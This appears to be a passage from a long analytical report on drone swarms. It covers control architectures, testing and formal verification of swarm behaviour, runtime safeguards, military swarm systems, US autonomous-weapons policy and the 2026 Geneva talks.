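| Adaptability | High | Low | High |
| Robust communications | Medium, with backups | High | High |

The ratings summarise trends in earlier research, not a new test. They contradict the paper's claim that central control with backups is best on every measure, because it scores lower than both alternatives on fault tolerance and communications. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich concede the alternatives' advantage in communications but think better human oversight outweighs it. That judgement is reasonable for a rescue with good radio coverage, but much less convincing where an enemy can jam the link, because a person cannot override drones that do not receive the order.

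They propose to reduce this weakness with backup command stations, a mesh network in which vehicles relay messages for one another, and some freedom for each vehicle to decide for itself within broad orders. The first two keep decisions in the centre, but the third makes the system a hybrid, which they rate low for human involvement. A designer who gives vehicles this freedom therefore gives up some of the oversight that was the reason for choosing central control.

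The OFFSET trials show how depending on a central link can cause problems. Taranta and colleagues point out that two neighbouring CCAST vehicles could exchange messages only if both were connected to the base station, which increased the risk of collision. RISE used a mesh network instead. The hours CCAST lost are stronger evidence against its single base station than against central planning, since a central planner can also use a mesh. But the planner still needs reports from the vehicles, and it will plan badly if those reports are half a minute old.

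A central planner can also depart from the commander's intent, as CCAST's dispatcher did when it assigned real drones. But such a mistake is easier to find and correct in a central planner. Engineers could add the missing limit to one program and check the result, without predicting how a hundred vehicles would coordinate under a new rule.

In the flooded valley, a central planner could stop drone 5 from leaving the crossing and show the operator the whole plan before any drone moved. It could not control drone 2 while the ridge blocked the signal. Drone 2's behaviour would then depend on the lost-link rule people had chosen before the flight, as it would in a decentralised swarm.

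## Testing and assuring the behaviour of a whole swarm

People who choose a swarm's rules before a flight need evidence that those rules will produce the behaviour they want. Assurance combines this evidence, which comes from tests, mathematical proofs and monitoring, with an argument that it is enough for the conditions in which the swarm will fly. Engineers have long experience of assuring single aircraft, but a swarm is harder to assure because drones that each pass inspection can still fail as a group.

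### Two robots that pass and three that fail

In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues studied a rule meant to keep a group of robots together without a leader. Each robot drives forward. If it loses radio contact with its neighbours, it turns round, and when it regains contact, it turns left or right and drives on. The researchers simplified the robots' world to a grid of 25 squares whose opposite edges join, where a robot can detect others only in the eight squares around it. They then used model checking, in which a computer works through every possible sequence of moves, to find out whether a robot that lost contact would always regain it.

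With two robots that moved at the same time, it always did, but with three it sometimes did not. In one failure, robots 1 and 2 start next to each other and drive north, while robot 3 starts beside them and drives south. Robot 3 loses contact after one move, turns round and follows the others indefinitely, staying two squares behind because it moves at the same speed. Robots 1 and 2 still have each other as neighbours, so the rule does not make them turn back. An engineer who tested these robots alone or in pairs would have found nothing wrong.

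Robotics researchers already knew that the rule can fail when only one link joins a robot to the rest of the group, and Dixon and colleagues reproduced the failure in a separate simulator, so the weakness is not an artefact of the simplified world. They also proved that a failure of this type on a small grid will occur on every larger one, although success on a small grid does not guarantee success on a larger one.

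The result also depended on whether the robots were assumed to move in turn or simultaneously. When they took turns, even two robots could lose each other permanently. Dixon and colleagues concluded that simultaneous movement was more realistic, because real robots check their contacts several times during each move. That reason is sensible, but it relies on knowledge of the robots that the computer could not have supplied.

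### Why testing cannot cover every case

In this model, a robot can be in any of 25 squares, face any of four directions and be in either of two modes, so it has 200 possible states. Three robots therefore have 8 million possible combinations of states. On a grid of 64 squares, they have 134 million, or 2.8 billion if the model also records which robot may move next.

Drones have many more possible states than these robots, and even a crude description of a swarm soon has too many combinations of states to check. Twenty drones with ten states each have 10^20 combinations. A computer that examined a billion of them every second would need more than 3,000 years.

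Flight tests can only sample these combinations. If a swarm fails on a fraction p of its missions, the chance that n independent missions all succeed is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5 per cent after about 3,000 missions, so a team that completes that many without a failure can claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one mission fails, the team needs about 4,700 in total to make the same claim.

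A flight by a hundred drones counts as only one trial of the swarm. To make this claim about a swarm as large as the one at China Lake, a team would have to launch about 300,000 drones, several hundred times as many as the Perdix programme had flown by early 2017.

The claim also covers only the conditions of the tests. Three thousand successes over a calm desert would not show what the swarm does in rain or under jamming. If all the missions used the same map and weather, they would not be independent, since the same favourable conditions could explain every success. After changing the software, the team has to start the count again unless it can show that the change does not affect the result, and a play that programmers write on the morning of a mission has no test record.

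### Robots that fail only partly

A team that can make only a few test flights can use them to test faults that are likely to harm the group. In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) looked for such faults in a swarm of wheeled robots that stay together by radio, move towards a beacon and surround it. A future swarm might surround an oil spill this way. They used failure mode and effect analysis, a standard engineering method of listing possible faults and working out the consequences of each.

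They considered six faults, each affecting one or a few robots, and five group behaviours: staying together, keeping a radio network, moving to the beacon, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the beacon.

| What fails in the robot | Effect on the group |
|---|---|
| Motors | Serious for the three behaviours that require the group to move; none for the others |
| Radio | Minor: the robot wanders off |
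| Obstacle sensors | Minor: the robot may hit an obstacle or the beacon |
| Beacon sensor | Almost none |
| Control software | At worst, the same as motor failure when the group has to move; otherwise minor |
| Everything | None, apart from the loss of the robot |

Of the 30 combinations of fault and behaviour, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six were serious. All six serious cases involved a robot that could not travel but kept transmitting. The other robots still count it as a neighbour, so when they move away and begin to lose contact with it, their rule turns them back, and the broken robot holds the swarm in place. A robot that fails completely transmits nothing, so the others drive round it.

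That judgement was made on paper, but Bjerknes and Winfield later tested the idea with ten small robots in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. The robots used infrared signals instead of radio to stay together. The researchers disabled one or two robots and timed how long the rest took to get clear of them on the way to a beacon, running each case ten times.

| Failure | Average time to get clear |
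|---|---|
| None (time to travel the same distance) | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, in the six runs that succeeded |

In the other four runs with two partly failed robots, the swarm never reached the beacon.

Adding robots would not necessarily help. Bjerknes and Winfield calculated that the delay grows in proportion to the number of robots, because a larger swarm of this kind moves more slowly and has further to go before all its members are clear. At that rate, a swarm of 100 would need nearly two and a half hours to escape from one partly failed member, and others would probably fail in the meantime. They estimated that if each robot ran for an average of eight hours between failures, a swarm of 40 would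 have only a 50 per cent chance of working. These figures extrapolate from experiments with ten robots, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

The result applies to tasks in which the robots must stay together. Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish these from tasks that one robot could do alone but several would finish sooner. If each drone searches its own piece of forest, the others can continue when one stops, so the usual argument that a swarm can absorb losses still holds.

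Drones also fail differently from wheeled robots, because a drone whose motors stop will fall. A drone caught in a tree with its radio still on, or the frozen drone in the flooded valley, would be closer to a wheeled robot whose motors have stopped. The Perdix team's test of removing a drone from the group may therefore have covered one of the milder faults.

Bjerknes and Winfield suggest giving each robot a kind of immune response, so that it recognises a failed neighbour and stops reacting to it. They admit that a partly failed neighbour is hard to recognise, because some of its signals are still normal.

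### Calculating whether a search will succeed

For a small swarm, engineers can calculate how often a behaviour will occur instead of estimating it from trials. In probabilistic model checking, they describe every state the swarm can be in and the probability of each change between states. Software then computes the exact probability of a chosen event across all possible runs.

Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*, applied this to small fixed-wing drones that search for a person in a disaster area and form a chain of radio relays back to base. The drones leave base one at a time and fly over a branching grid of points 100 metres apart. A drone that finds an empty point stays there as a relay. Later drones pass over it and go left or right, and are more likely to take the branch with more "pheromone", a number that relays store and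 passing drones increase. A relay whose pheromone runs out returns to base.

At the first fork, the probability of going left is

(0.75 + L)² / [(0.75 + L)² + (0.75 + R)²]

where L and R are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, from 0 to 1. If the left branch has the maximum and nobody has explored the right, a drone goes left with a probability of about 84 per cent. The constant 0.75 keeps some drones exploring. At later forks, a correction allows for the number of routes that lead to each point.

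Gainer and colleagues checked how likely a drone was to reach the person's position within 30 minutes. For a swarm of five, the probability was 89 or 98 per cent for points 200 metres from base, depending on the point, but only between 4 and 32 per cent for those 500 metres away. A rescue commander could use these figures before launch, for instance to decide that five drones are too few for a person who may be 500 metres away.

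The calculation is exact only for the model. To keep the model small, Gainer and colleagues made one drone leave base every 10 seconds, whereas in the original simulations the gap varied from 7.5 to 22.5 seconds. Drones in the model are always at a grid point, and they land when they return instead of setting out again. Pheromone levels change in discrete steps rather than continuously.

The model also assumes that drones never collide. In the original simulations, 2.6 per cent of 7,500 drones collided over 500 missions, or about one collision every five missions if each involved two drones. Gainer and colleagues considered this low enough to ignore. That may be reasonable for estimating whether the swarm finds someone, but a model that ignores collisions would be a poor basis for telling people under the flight path that they are safe.

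Even with these simplifications, the full calculation worked only for swarms of up to seven drones. For larger swarms, the researchers had to sample runs of the model. Sampling has the same statistical limits as testing, though the runs are much cheaper than flights.

The method can handle larger swarms if it counts the drones in each state instead of tracking each drone. Twenty identical drones with ten possible states each have 10^20 combinations of individual states, but only about 10 million combinations of counts. Konur, Dixon and Fisher used this approach in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours* to study swarms of 100 to 500 robots that collect food. They used the PRISM model checker, as Gainer and colleagues did, and report that it can analyse models with as many as 10^10 states. In one case, with up to 200 robots, they calculated a 99 per cent probability that at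 least ten would be searching at any time after the first 2,000 seconds.

The same kind of count could show whether at least one drone stays over a damaged crossing, but not whether that drone is the only one with a loudspeaker, because the model no longer distinguishes between individual drones. Konur and colleagues also left out the time that robots spend avoiding one another, which would matter in a crowded swarm.

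### AERoS and the cloakroom swarm

Tests, fault analysis and model checking each cover part of the problem, so developers need a way to decide which evidence to collect and how to combine it. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) proposes a process for this, adapted from guidance on the safety of machine learning, and illustrates it with a swarm of robots that stores and returns coats at public events. The process has six stages, and developers may have to return to an earlier one if they find a problem.

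To set the scope, the developers list what could go wrong for the whole group, such as robots blocking a path that people need. They describe the room, the robots' sensors and radio range, and what the swarm should achieve. They also trace how a fault in one robot could affect its neighbours and then the whole group, though Abeywickrama and colleagues acknowledge that real chains of events are hard to separate into distinct causes.

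**Requirements.** The developers then give each hazard a measurable limit. At any time, fewer than 10 per cent of the robots may be stationary (not having moved for more than 10 seconds) outside the delivery area. A robot within 3 metres of a guest must travel at less than a quarter of a metre per second. If a tenth of the robots lose all communication, the number of stationary robots must not rise by 10 per cent or more. To protect the staff, a trained person should monitor between 5 and 20 robots, and fewer than five robots may send that person help requests at the same time. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the researchers checked nearly all of them in simulation.

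**Data.** Next the developers decide what the tests must include and how to measure success. The simulations must cover sloping floors and communication faults, with an equal number of runs in each environment. A coat box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. Without the second condition, a box with a robot stuck under it could count as delivered.

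Designers write or evolve rules for individual robots and test them until the group performs well enough. AERoS requires designers to record why they chose their rules and how those rules are meant to meet the requirements, but it doesn't provide a formula for deriving the rules from the desired group behaviour.

During verification, the developers check the finished rules against every requirement, using a method that suits each one. Abeywickrama and colleagues recommend a physical test or a simulation for a robot with faulty wheels, because its movement is hard to describe mathematically. For the limit on stationary robots, they recommend a probabilistic model, which can show how long robots stay in each state.

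In the final stage, deployment, the developers put the rules into real robots and test them in a controlled setting, with a way to shut down the whole swarm in an emergency. They log the differences they expect between the tests and normal use.

At each stage the developers also write part of a safety case, an argument that connects each claim about the swarm to the evidence for it. The main advantage of a safety case over a collection of test results is that an assessor can see, for example, that a claim about communication faults rests on simulations alone. But the process depends heavily on the limits that people choose. In a swarm of five, one stationary robot is 20 per cent of the group, so the 10 per cent limit would forbid any robot to stop outside the delivery area for more than 10 seconds. In a swarm of 100, the same limit would allow nine robots to stand in front of the same door.

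### Robots at the fire exit

Abeywickrama and colleagues did not work through the whole process in 2023, but some of them later tested one requirement in detail. In *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024), five robots had to find three carriers in a square arena 3.7 metres wide and take them to one side of it. No robot was allowed to enter a zone in front of the fire exit.

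The robots broke this requirement in every kind of test. In a mathematical model built from 1,000 runs of a simple simulator, a robot was in the forbidden zone in 7 per cent of states. In ten runs of a more realistic simulator, the corresponding figure was 23 per cent. In five runs with real robots, a robot was in the zone for an average of 73 seconds out of 200, or about 37 per cent of the time.

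Five runs are too few to give a precise rate, and the cameras tracking the real robots sometimes lost sight of them. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on one kind of evidence. All the methods correctly showed that the robots would block the exit, but the cheapest method put the problem at about a fifth of the level seen in the arena.

This happened because the robots wandered at random while searching and had no information about where the exit was. The researchers suggest placing a Bluetooth beacon there and programming the robots to avoid it. No component had failed, and the test detected the problem only because a person had thought about fires and written a requirement. Without that requirement, the developers might have recorded the same five runs as successful deliveries.

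### Learned behaviour and missing standards

AERoS does not cover robots that change their behaviour through machine learning. Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest combining AERoS with the guidance they based it on, which covers software that learns from a fixed set of examples before use. This could provide evidence about the image software in one drone, but the developers would still have to test how twenty drones behave when they share the same mistaken sighting.

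A team can at least test the version of the software that will fly if learning stops before the flight, but drones that keep learning during missions change their software, so earlier trials no longer apply to it. One compromise would be to let the drones collect data in flight but install new behaviour only on the ground, after another round of group tests. The swarm would adapt more slowly, but its test results would still apply to the version in use.

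In 2023, developers could not rely on standards to decide how much testing a swarm needs. Abeywickrama and colleagues found that the international standards for industrial and service robots covered the safety of individual robots but not hazards that arise from the group. The newer guidance on machine learning that they reviewed, including a concept paper from the European Union's aviation safety agency, did not address swarms either. A manufacturer could follow all these documents and still have no agreed test for whether the group blocks an exit. Military law adds its own duties to test weapons, which the next section covers.

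### Monitors and boundaries in flight

No test programme covers every situation, so engineers can add safeguards that work during the mission. One such safeguard is a runtime monitor, a small program that checks each action proposed by the planning software against fixed limits before the motors carry it out. It blocks or changes any action that would break a limit. Because the monitor is much simpler than the planning software, engineers can check it more thoroughly.

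*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes a monitor for a single inspection robot that measures radiation. The monitor limits the robot's speed and operating mode according to the radiation level. If the level becomes critical, the robot stops and waits for someone to collect it.

This design, though safe for a single robot, could cause trouble if copied into every member of a swarm. In Winfield and Nembrini's swarm, a robot that stops but keeps its radio on holds the others in place. A stopped member should therefore also signal its neighbours to disregard it.

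Monitors that each check one drone can also approve a set of actions that together break a rule. Suppose drones 4 and 5 are both watching the crossing in the flooded valley, and each may leave as long as the other is there. Both try to leave at the same moment in response to a sighting. Each monitor confirms that the other drone is present and approves the departure, and a few seconds later no drone is watching the crossing. Assigning one drone as the watcher and requiring it to stay until its replacement arrives would prevent this.

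A geographic boundary is a limit of this kind on a drone's position. It may keep the drone inside an area or outside one, such as the airspace around a hospital. The boundary has to allow for stopping distance. A drone that flies at 15 metres a second, takes one second to react and brakes at 5 metres per second squared travels 15 metres before braking and another 22.5 metres while braking. With a possible positioning error of 5 metres, it should begin to react at least 42.5 metres before the line.

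Boundaries set before take-off work without a radio link, but a new one has to reach the drones. A drone behind a ridge that misses the order to leave a helicopter's landing site will also miss a new boundary around that site. One remedy is to make permission to stay in an area expire. If drone 2 may stay over the south bank for only two minutes unless the operator renews its permission, it will leave even if it hears nothing. But a jammer could then clear the swarm out of an area by blocking the renewals.

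### Authentication, logs and abort commands

Authentication protects a swarm against forged messages. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the contents of a message, and the receiver checks that the code matches. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid code, and a number in each message lets the receiver reject an old order that an attacker has recorded and sent again. However, the code proves only where a message came from. A drone with a dirty lens or a frozen program can send wrong data with a valid code, as can a drone whose key an enemy has captured.

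A decision log records what each drone received, what it decided and why. It may be the only way to reconstruct how a group decision arose, though it cannot prevent a mistake on the current mission. To make this reconstruction possible, the drones need synchronised clocks and the source labels that prevent double counting. They should also send one another short summaries of their logs when bandwidth allows, so that some record survives if a drone is lost.

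An abort command lets the operator stop a mission that is going wrong. Its designers have to decide what a drone in the air should do when told to stop, and as with a lost-link rule, no single action suits every drone. Aborting the whole mission in the valley would also leave the crossing unwatched, so the operator needs separate commands for one drone, one task and the whole swarm.

The table applies these safeguards to the ways in which the valley mission could go wrong.

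| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor with fixed limits | Drone 5 leaving the crossing, if a limit requires a watcher | A sighting that several drones relay and count again, unless a limit requires separate photographs |
| Geographic boundary | A frozen drone drawing the search out of the permitted area | The same drone drawing the search to the wrong place inside that area |
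| Authentication | False orders and outsiders posing as members | Wrong data from a genuine drone, repeated sightings and badly chosen scores |
| Decision log | All of these after the flight, if the records survive | Everything during the flight |
| Abort command | Any departure that the operator notices in time | Drones that the command does not reach, and mistakes that look like success |

### Wishes that nobody wrote down

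Monitors and boundaries check the swarm's behaviour against limits that people have written. Suppose a farmer is leading cattle along a narrow embankment to escape the flood. The drones fly low over them for a clear picture, and the cattle panic. The commander would certainly have wanted the drones to stay away, but nobody mentioned cattle. The drones stay above their minimum height and inside their boundary, every message is genuine, and the log shows that each rule worked. The operator can abort the flight, but only after noticing the animals and realising what they might do.

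Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its written requirements, from validation, which checks whether it does what people need in the real world. The swarm over the embankment would pass verification. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote in 2024 that validation is better understood as a level of confidence than as a yes or no, partly because people can disagree about what makes a system fit for purpose.

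Model checking cannot fill this gap, because someone has to state a property before the software can check it. Winfield and Nembrini point out that there is no formal method for identifying hazards. A group of people has to think of as many as they can, including unlikely ones. Their backgrounds matter, because a roboticist may think of a frozen program but is less likely than a local farmer to think of the cattle.

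The commander may also find it easier to recognise an unwanted action than to imagine it beforehand. Before approving a play, the commander could watch recordings of it from several simulated missions, including some in which the swarm completes its task. A commander who sees drones pass low over a road might ask who could be on it. The developers could then add a requirement and repeat the relevant tests. This would work only if the simulation included people and animals, which a designer who never thought of them would probably have left out.

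Tighter permissions offer some protection even against hazards that nobody foresees. If the drones must stay above 60 metres unless the operator approves a lower pass, they are less likely to frighten cattle, damage a power line or blow debris at a rescuer. They would also get poorer pictures and have to wait for approval before descending at each promising place. When a missing person may be drowning, that delay could do more harm than unapproved low flights would.

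## Swarms in war and the rules on commander's intent

A commander in war has less chance to correct a swarm than a rescue commander does, because the enemy jams the radio, and an uncorrected mistake can kill people. Armed forces want swarms anyway, partly because drones need so many people to run them. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a reprint of a 2026 Economist article, reports that even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain. It also describes several systems that armies are using or testing.

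| System | What a person decides | What the drones settle | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasika (Sine Engineering, Ukraine) | The waiting area, the targets and when to strike | Their routes to the area | Small scale; no number |
| Swarmer (Ukraine) | The target, which the operator finds with a scout drone | The bombers' attack | 3 in combat, up to 25 in tests |
| Nemyx (Auterion, United States) | The target | Which drone attacks what, and which replaces a lost one | Several, in a video |
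| V2U (Russia) | Unclear | Which drone takes over after a miss | No number |

### What the drones decide for themselves

Pasika ("apiary") leaves its drones the fewest decisions about an attack. It works with first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers through a camera feed. The drones fly themselves to an area chosen by people, communicate by radio and circle there until the operator orders them to strike a target. If they coordinate badly, a drone may arrive late or in the wrong place, but they do not choose what to attack.

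Swarmer's drones have more freedom, because the bombers attack automatically once the operator has found a target. The firm reportedly had its first success in September 2025, with one scout and two bombers under a single operator. It says it has tested swarms of up to 25. Success with three drones is weak evidence of how 25 would behave, because 25 drones can affect one another in far more ways.

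The V2U, a Russian attack drone, coordinates with others by sight. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which show its place in a queue. A red drone might attack the most important target and an orange one the next. If the orange drone sees the red one miss, it takes over that target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may act out of turn, and the drones behind it may follow.

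An invented case shows how this might happen and why it could matter. Red, orange, yellow, green and blue drones are assigned targets 1 to 5, in that order. Target 2 is a lorry parked beside an occupied house, and the commander has judged that one warhead would spare the house but two might not. Smoke hides the orange drone from the yellow one. The yellow drone's software treats a missing predecessor as lost, so the yellow drone moves up to target 2, and the green and blue drones then move up to targets 3 and 4. Every drone follows its rule, but two warheads hit the lorry, the second damages the house, and no drone attacks target 5.

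The yellow drone cannot detect whether the orange one has crashed or is out of view, and it follows the same rule in either case. Drone 2 in the flooded valley had a similar problem when a single lost-link rule applied to every drone. The Straits Times describes queue-jumping by the V2U as a risk but reports no case of it.

Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile has used a simpler arrangement for more than 20 years. The first missile in a salvo attacks the highest-priority target, the second attacks the next, and so on. A V2U can also take over the target of a drone that misses. This makes better use of the drones, but it also makes the mistake at the lorry possible, because a drone can change its target based on its estimate of what has happened to another.

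Nemyx, made by the American firm Auterion, also attacks targets in priority order and replaces lost drones, but its drones coordinate by exchanging messages, so smoke should disrupt them less. Jamming could have much the same effect as smoke, however, if the other drones treat one that is only out of radio contact as lost and one of them takes over its target.

### Makers' claims and one operator's view

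Most of what the public knows about these swarms comes from the firms that sell them. The description of Nemyx comes from Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, and the figure of 25 drones comes from Swarmer. In January 2026 the Pentagon released a video in which several drones using Nemyx hit targets in quick succession. The video, like the film of Perdix over China Lake, shows that the system can work but not how often.

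Reports from the front are hard to interpret too. In March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones along a narrow front, and The Straits Times suggests that swarms may have played a role. The number alone is poor evidence of this, since several hundred pilots could each have flown one drone. Some Ukrainian analysts thought that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mainly because radio networks that let many drones share data are hard to scale up. In 2021 the Israeli military used what the newspaper calls the first combat drone swarm to track groups firing rockets in Gaza, but it is unclear how those drones communicated, so outsiders can't tell what they decided together.

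The article quotes one soldier who has used such a system, an operator in Ukraine's National Guard with the call-sign Samosud. He says Pasika has been highly effective against massed Russian assaults that might have been too fast to stop with individual drones. His account is more useful than a maker's claim, but it is one person's view of the results. He does not say how often the drones failed to arrive where he wanted them or how often he had to intervene.

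His account also suggests that a soldier facing an assault may rely on a swarm because nothing else is fast enough, even if he has doubts about it. The laboratory experiments did not reproduce this pressure, since volunteers could rate a simulated swarm as untrustworthy with almost no consequences for themselves. Military services should therefore be careful about treating frequent use as proof that operators trust a system, or that it deserves their trust.

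### The British Army's test bed

The British Army is in a better position to collect such evidence. In September 2026 its partner Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, announced that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a test bed of eight drones. Two industrial teams, led by Applied Intuition and Saab-owned BlueBear, had supplied competing versions. The Army is mainly interested in tasks such as reconnaissance for troops near the front, and plans more trials for 2026 and 2027.

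Soldiers now operate the swarm, which makes these trials more relevant to trust than most of the experiments with students and online volunteers. Dstl's announcement confirms that the Army has a swarm to experiment with and calls the work successful, but it gives no figures for completed missions, lost links or overridden decisions, and does not say whether anyone measured the operators' trust. Readers therefore cannot yet judge from it how well the swarm does what its commanders want.

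The remaining trials could supply this evidence with little extra work. Operators could predict the drones' tracks before each flight, as the Perdix team might have asked them to do. They could also write down what the swarm should achieve and what it must avoid, and someone other than the makers could compare those notes with what the swarm did. With eight drones, a team could reconstruct most departures from the plan by hand, but this will become much harder as the swarms grow.

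### What American policy requires

United States policy on autonomous weapons refers explicitly to the commander's intentions. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, requires tests, training and doctrine that give "sufficient confidence" in how a weapon will behave. The weapon should complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other conditions that are "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input".

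The intentions in the clause set the limits of an attack, which is narrower than a general duty to do what the commander wants. The weapon has to stay within those limits, but the clause requires only confidence, not certainty, that it will do so. The 2012 edition was stricter on this point, as Scharre (2023) pointed out when the new edition appeared, because it said that the measures would "ensure" this behaviour. However, the old clause limited only the duration of an attack, while the new one also limits its location and other conditions.

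The directive requires a senior official to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but it does not specify how much confidence is sufficient. The choice of thresholds matters a great deal for swarms because a team may need thousands of test missions to demonstrate a low failure rate.

Another passage of the 2012 edition, quoted by the military news site DefenceTalk, defined an "unintended engagement" as one that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. This includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The damage to the house beside the lorry would fit that definition. One aim of the 2023 edition is still to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

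The policy requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains that it does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief. The policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further intervention once a person has activated it. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a single Swedish drone did something like this in 2026, though it relied on a map that a person had drawn.

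The clause on intentions also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, so an American version of Pasika or Swarmer would have to meet it even though a person picks the target. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before armed forces field them, but the American version would probably not need this approval because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. Some autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks under an operator's supervision are also exempt.

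An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. This could restrict the practice that Roper praised at China Lake, where his team wrote a new manoeuvre for Perdix within hours. A unit that did the same with an armed autonomous swarm would have to ask whether the approval still covered the swarm with its new manoeuvre.

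The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, so it would not apply to a swarm that only searches and reports. Verbruggen points out that such a swarm can still supply the information that leads to a deadly attack. It could also stray into another country's airspace, and that country might not be able to tell whether the swarm was armed and might treat the intrusion as an attack.

The January 2023 edition was still the latest in June 2026, according to the standards catalogue GlobalSpec. Its definitions were in dispute, however, and in July Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating them rather than replacing them.

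### How a leaderless swarm could comply

Limits on time and place are fairly easy for a leaderless swarm to keep, because each drone can check its own clock and map.

A limit on the whole group is harder to obey because a single drone may be unable to check it. In the invented attack, each drone stayed within the permitted time and area and struck a target on the commander's list. But the commander also wanted only one drone to strike the lorry, and the yellow drone could not check this alone. To obey the American clause, the swarm must treat a drone that loses sight of the other as unable to stay within the limits. When the yellow drone lost sight of the orange one, it should therefore have broken off or asked for instructions instead of moving up.

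However, smoke can now stop an attack that the commander wanted, and an enemy who learned the rule would make smoke on purpose. A military service may therefore prefer the rule that keeps the attack going. This is probably the main conflict between making a swarm resilient and making it follow its orders.

Designers could reduce the conflict by letting only one drone at a time hold permission to strike a given target. The orange drone would start with the permission for target 2. It could pass the permission to the yellow drone by radio, but it would have to give up its own before sending the message. If the message got lost, neither drone could strike and the lorry might survive, but the two drones could never both have permission to hit it. The commander could require this rule for the lorry and let any drone take over a target that stands alone in a field.

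The same method would help a larger swarm that splits. Suppose the commander allows six drones to make three strikes in all, and jamming divides them into two groups of three. If each group counts only the strikes it knows about, each could make three, for a total of six. If three of the drones instead carry permission for one strike each, the swarm can make at most three, however it divides. Both arrangements work only if the drones' software and keys are intact, since a captured drone could strike without permission.

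Querying the operator is also more complicated when a swarm has no leader. If the drones had to agree that something was wrong before one of them contacted the operator, the only drone that had detected a problem might be outvoted. It would be safer to let any drone suspend its own attack and query the operator without a vote. The software would then have to combine repeated queries, or the operator might receive twenty versions of the same one. When jamming blocks these queries, the drones can only stop.

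An armed drone that breaks off an attack may have to carry its warhead home or land with it in a field. Verbruggen warns that drones shot down during a swarm attack could leave unexploded weapons that kill civilians, make land unusable or leak toxic material. A drone that broke off and landed in the wrong place could do the same.

The requirement to stop or ask works only if the swarm can detect that it is leaving the limits. A drone can detect that time has run out or that it cannot see its neighbour, but it will not detect that three reports of a tank all came from one mistaken photograph. In that case the swarm's confidence is high, nothing triggers a stop, and the operator has to catch the error.

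For this reason, the directive's rules on displays matter as much as its clause on intentions. A display must be easy for trained operators to understand and give "transparent feedback on system status", with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The relevant staff must also be able to audit and explain the technology and its data sources, which would be difficult if a swarm kept no record of how its drones reached agreement. Under the department's ethical principles for AI, it should also be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways, but it could not deactivate a swarm that cannot receive the order.

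### Legal checks before and during an attack

International law requires states to review new weapons and methods of warfare while they are still studying or developing them, to find out whether their use would break the law. These are called Article 36 reviews. A state that waits until a swarm is finished is late, because by then it will have spent money on the design and staked its reputation on it. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that many states lacked adequate procedures for such reviews, and that it was unclear how the reviews applied to some jointly funded European projects.

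Reviewing one drone, like testing one, would not be enough, because a V2U-like drone could pass every test when it flies alone and might still attack the wrong target in a group. The reviewers would have to watch several fly together through smoke and ask what each would do when it lost sight of another. The American directive lends some support to this approach, since it calls for realistic tests against enemies who adapt, and for further testing when the weapon or its surroundings change.

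The law also imposes duties just before and during an attack. Legal advisers normally check a planned attack before launch, and a pilot or the operator of a single drone checks again before firing in case the situation has changed. Verbruggen expects this second check to be harder with a swarm, because reports arrive late and cheap drones carry simple sensors. If the swarm devises its own plan for carrying out the mission, nobody can guarantee in advance that the plan will be lawful.

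The delay matters because a target's status can change within seconds. A fighter who surrenders is protected from attack. Suppose an operator with a Pasika-like system orders a strike, the drone needs 30 seconds to arrive, and the fighter surrenders after 20. A person chose the target, but the decision is now out of date. That choice still counts as control only if the operator can see the surrender and call off the drone in the last ten seconds.

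### Geneva after November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. Its seventh review conference ended early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status.

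Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", and the conference settled on "develop", as its president explained in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. He expects the talks to clarify which weapons the law prohibits and which weapons states may keep under regulation.

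The UN's disarmament chief called the result a significant achievement and noted that a binding treaty is still possible. In AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), a campaigner called it "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Both views fit the text, which gives governments a task and a date but does not require them to accept any limits.

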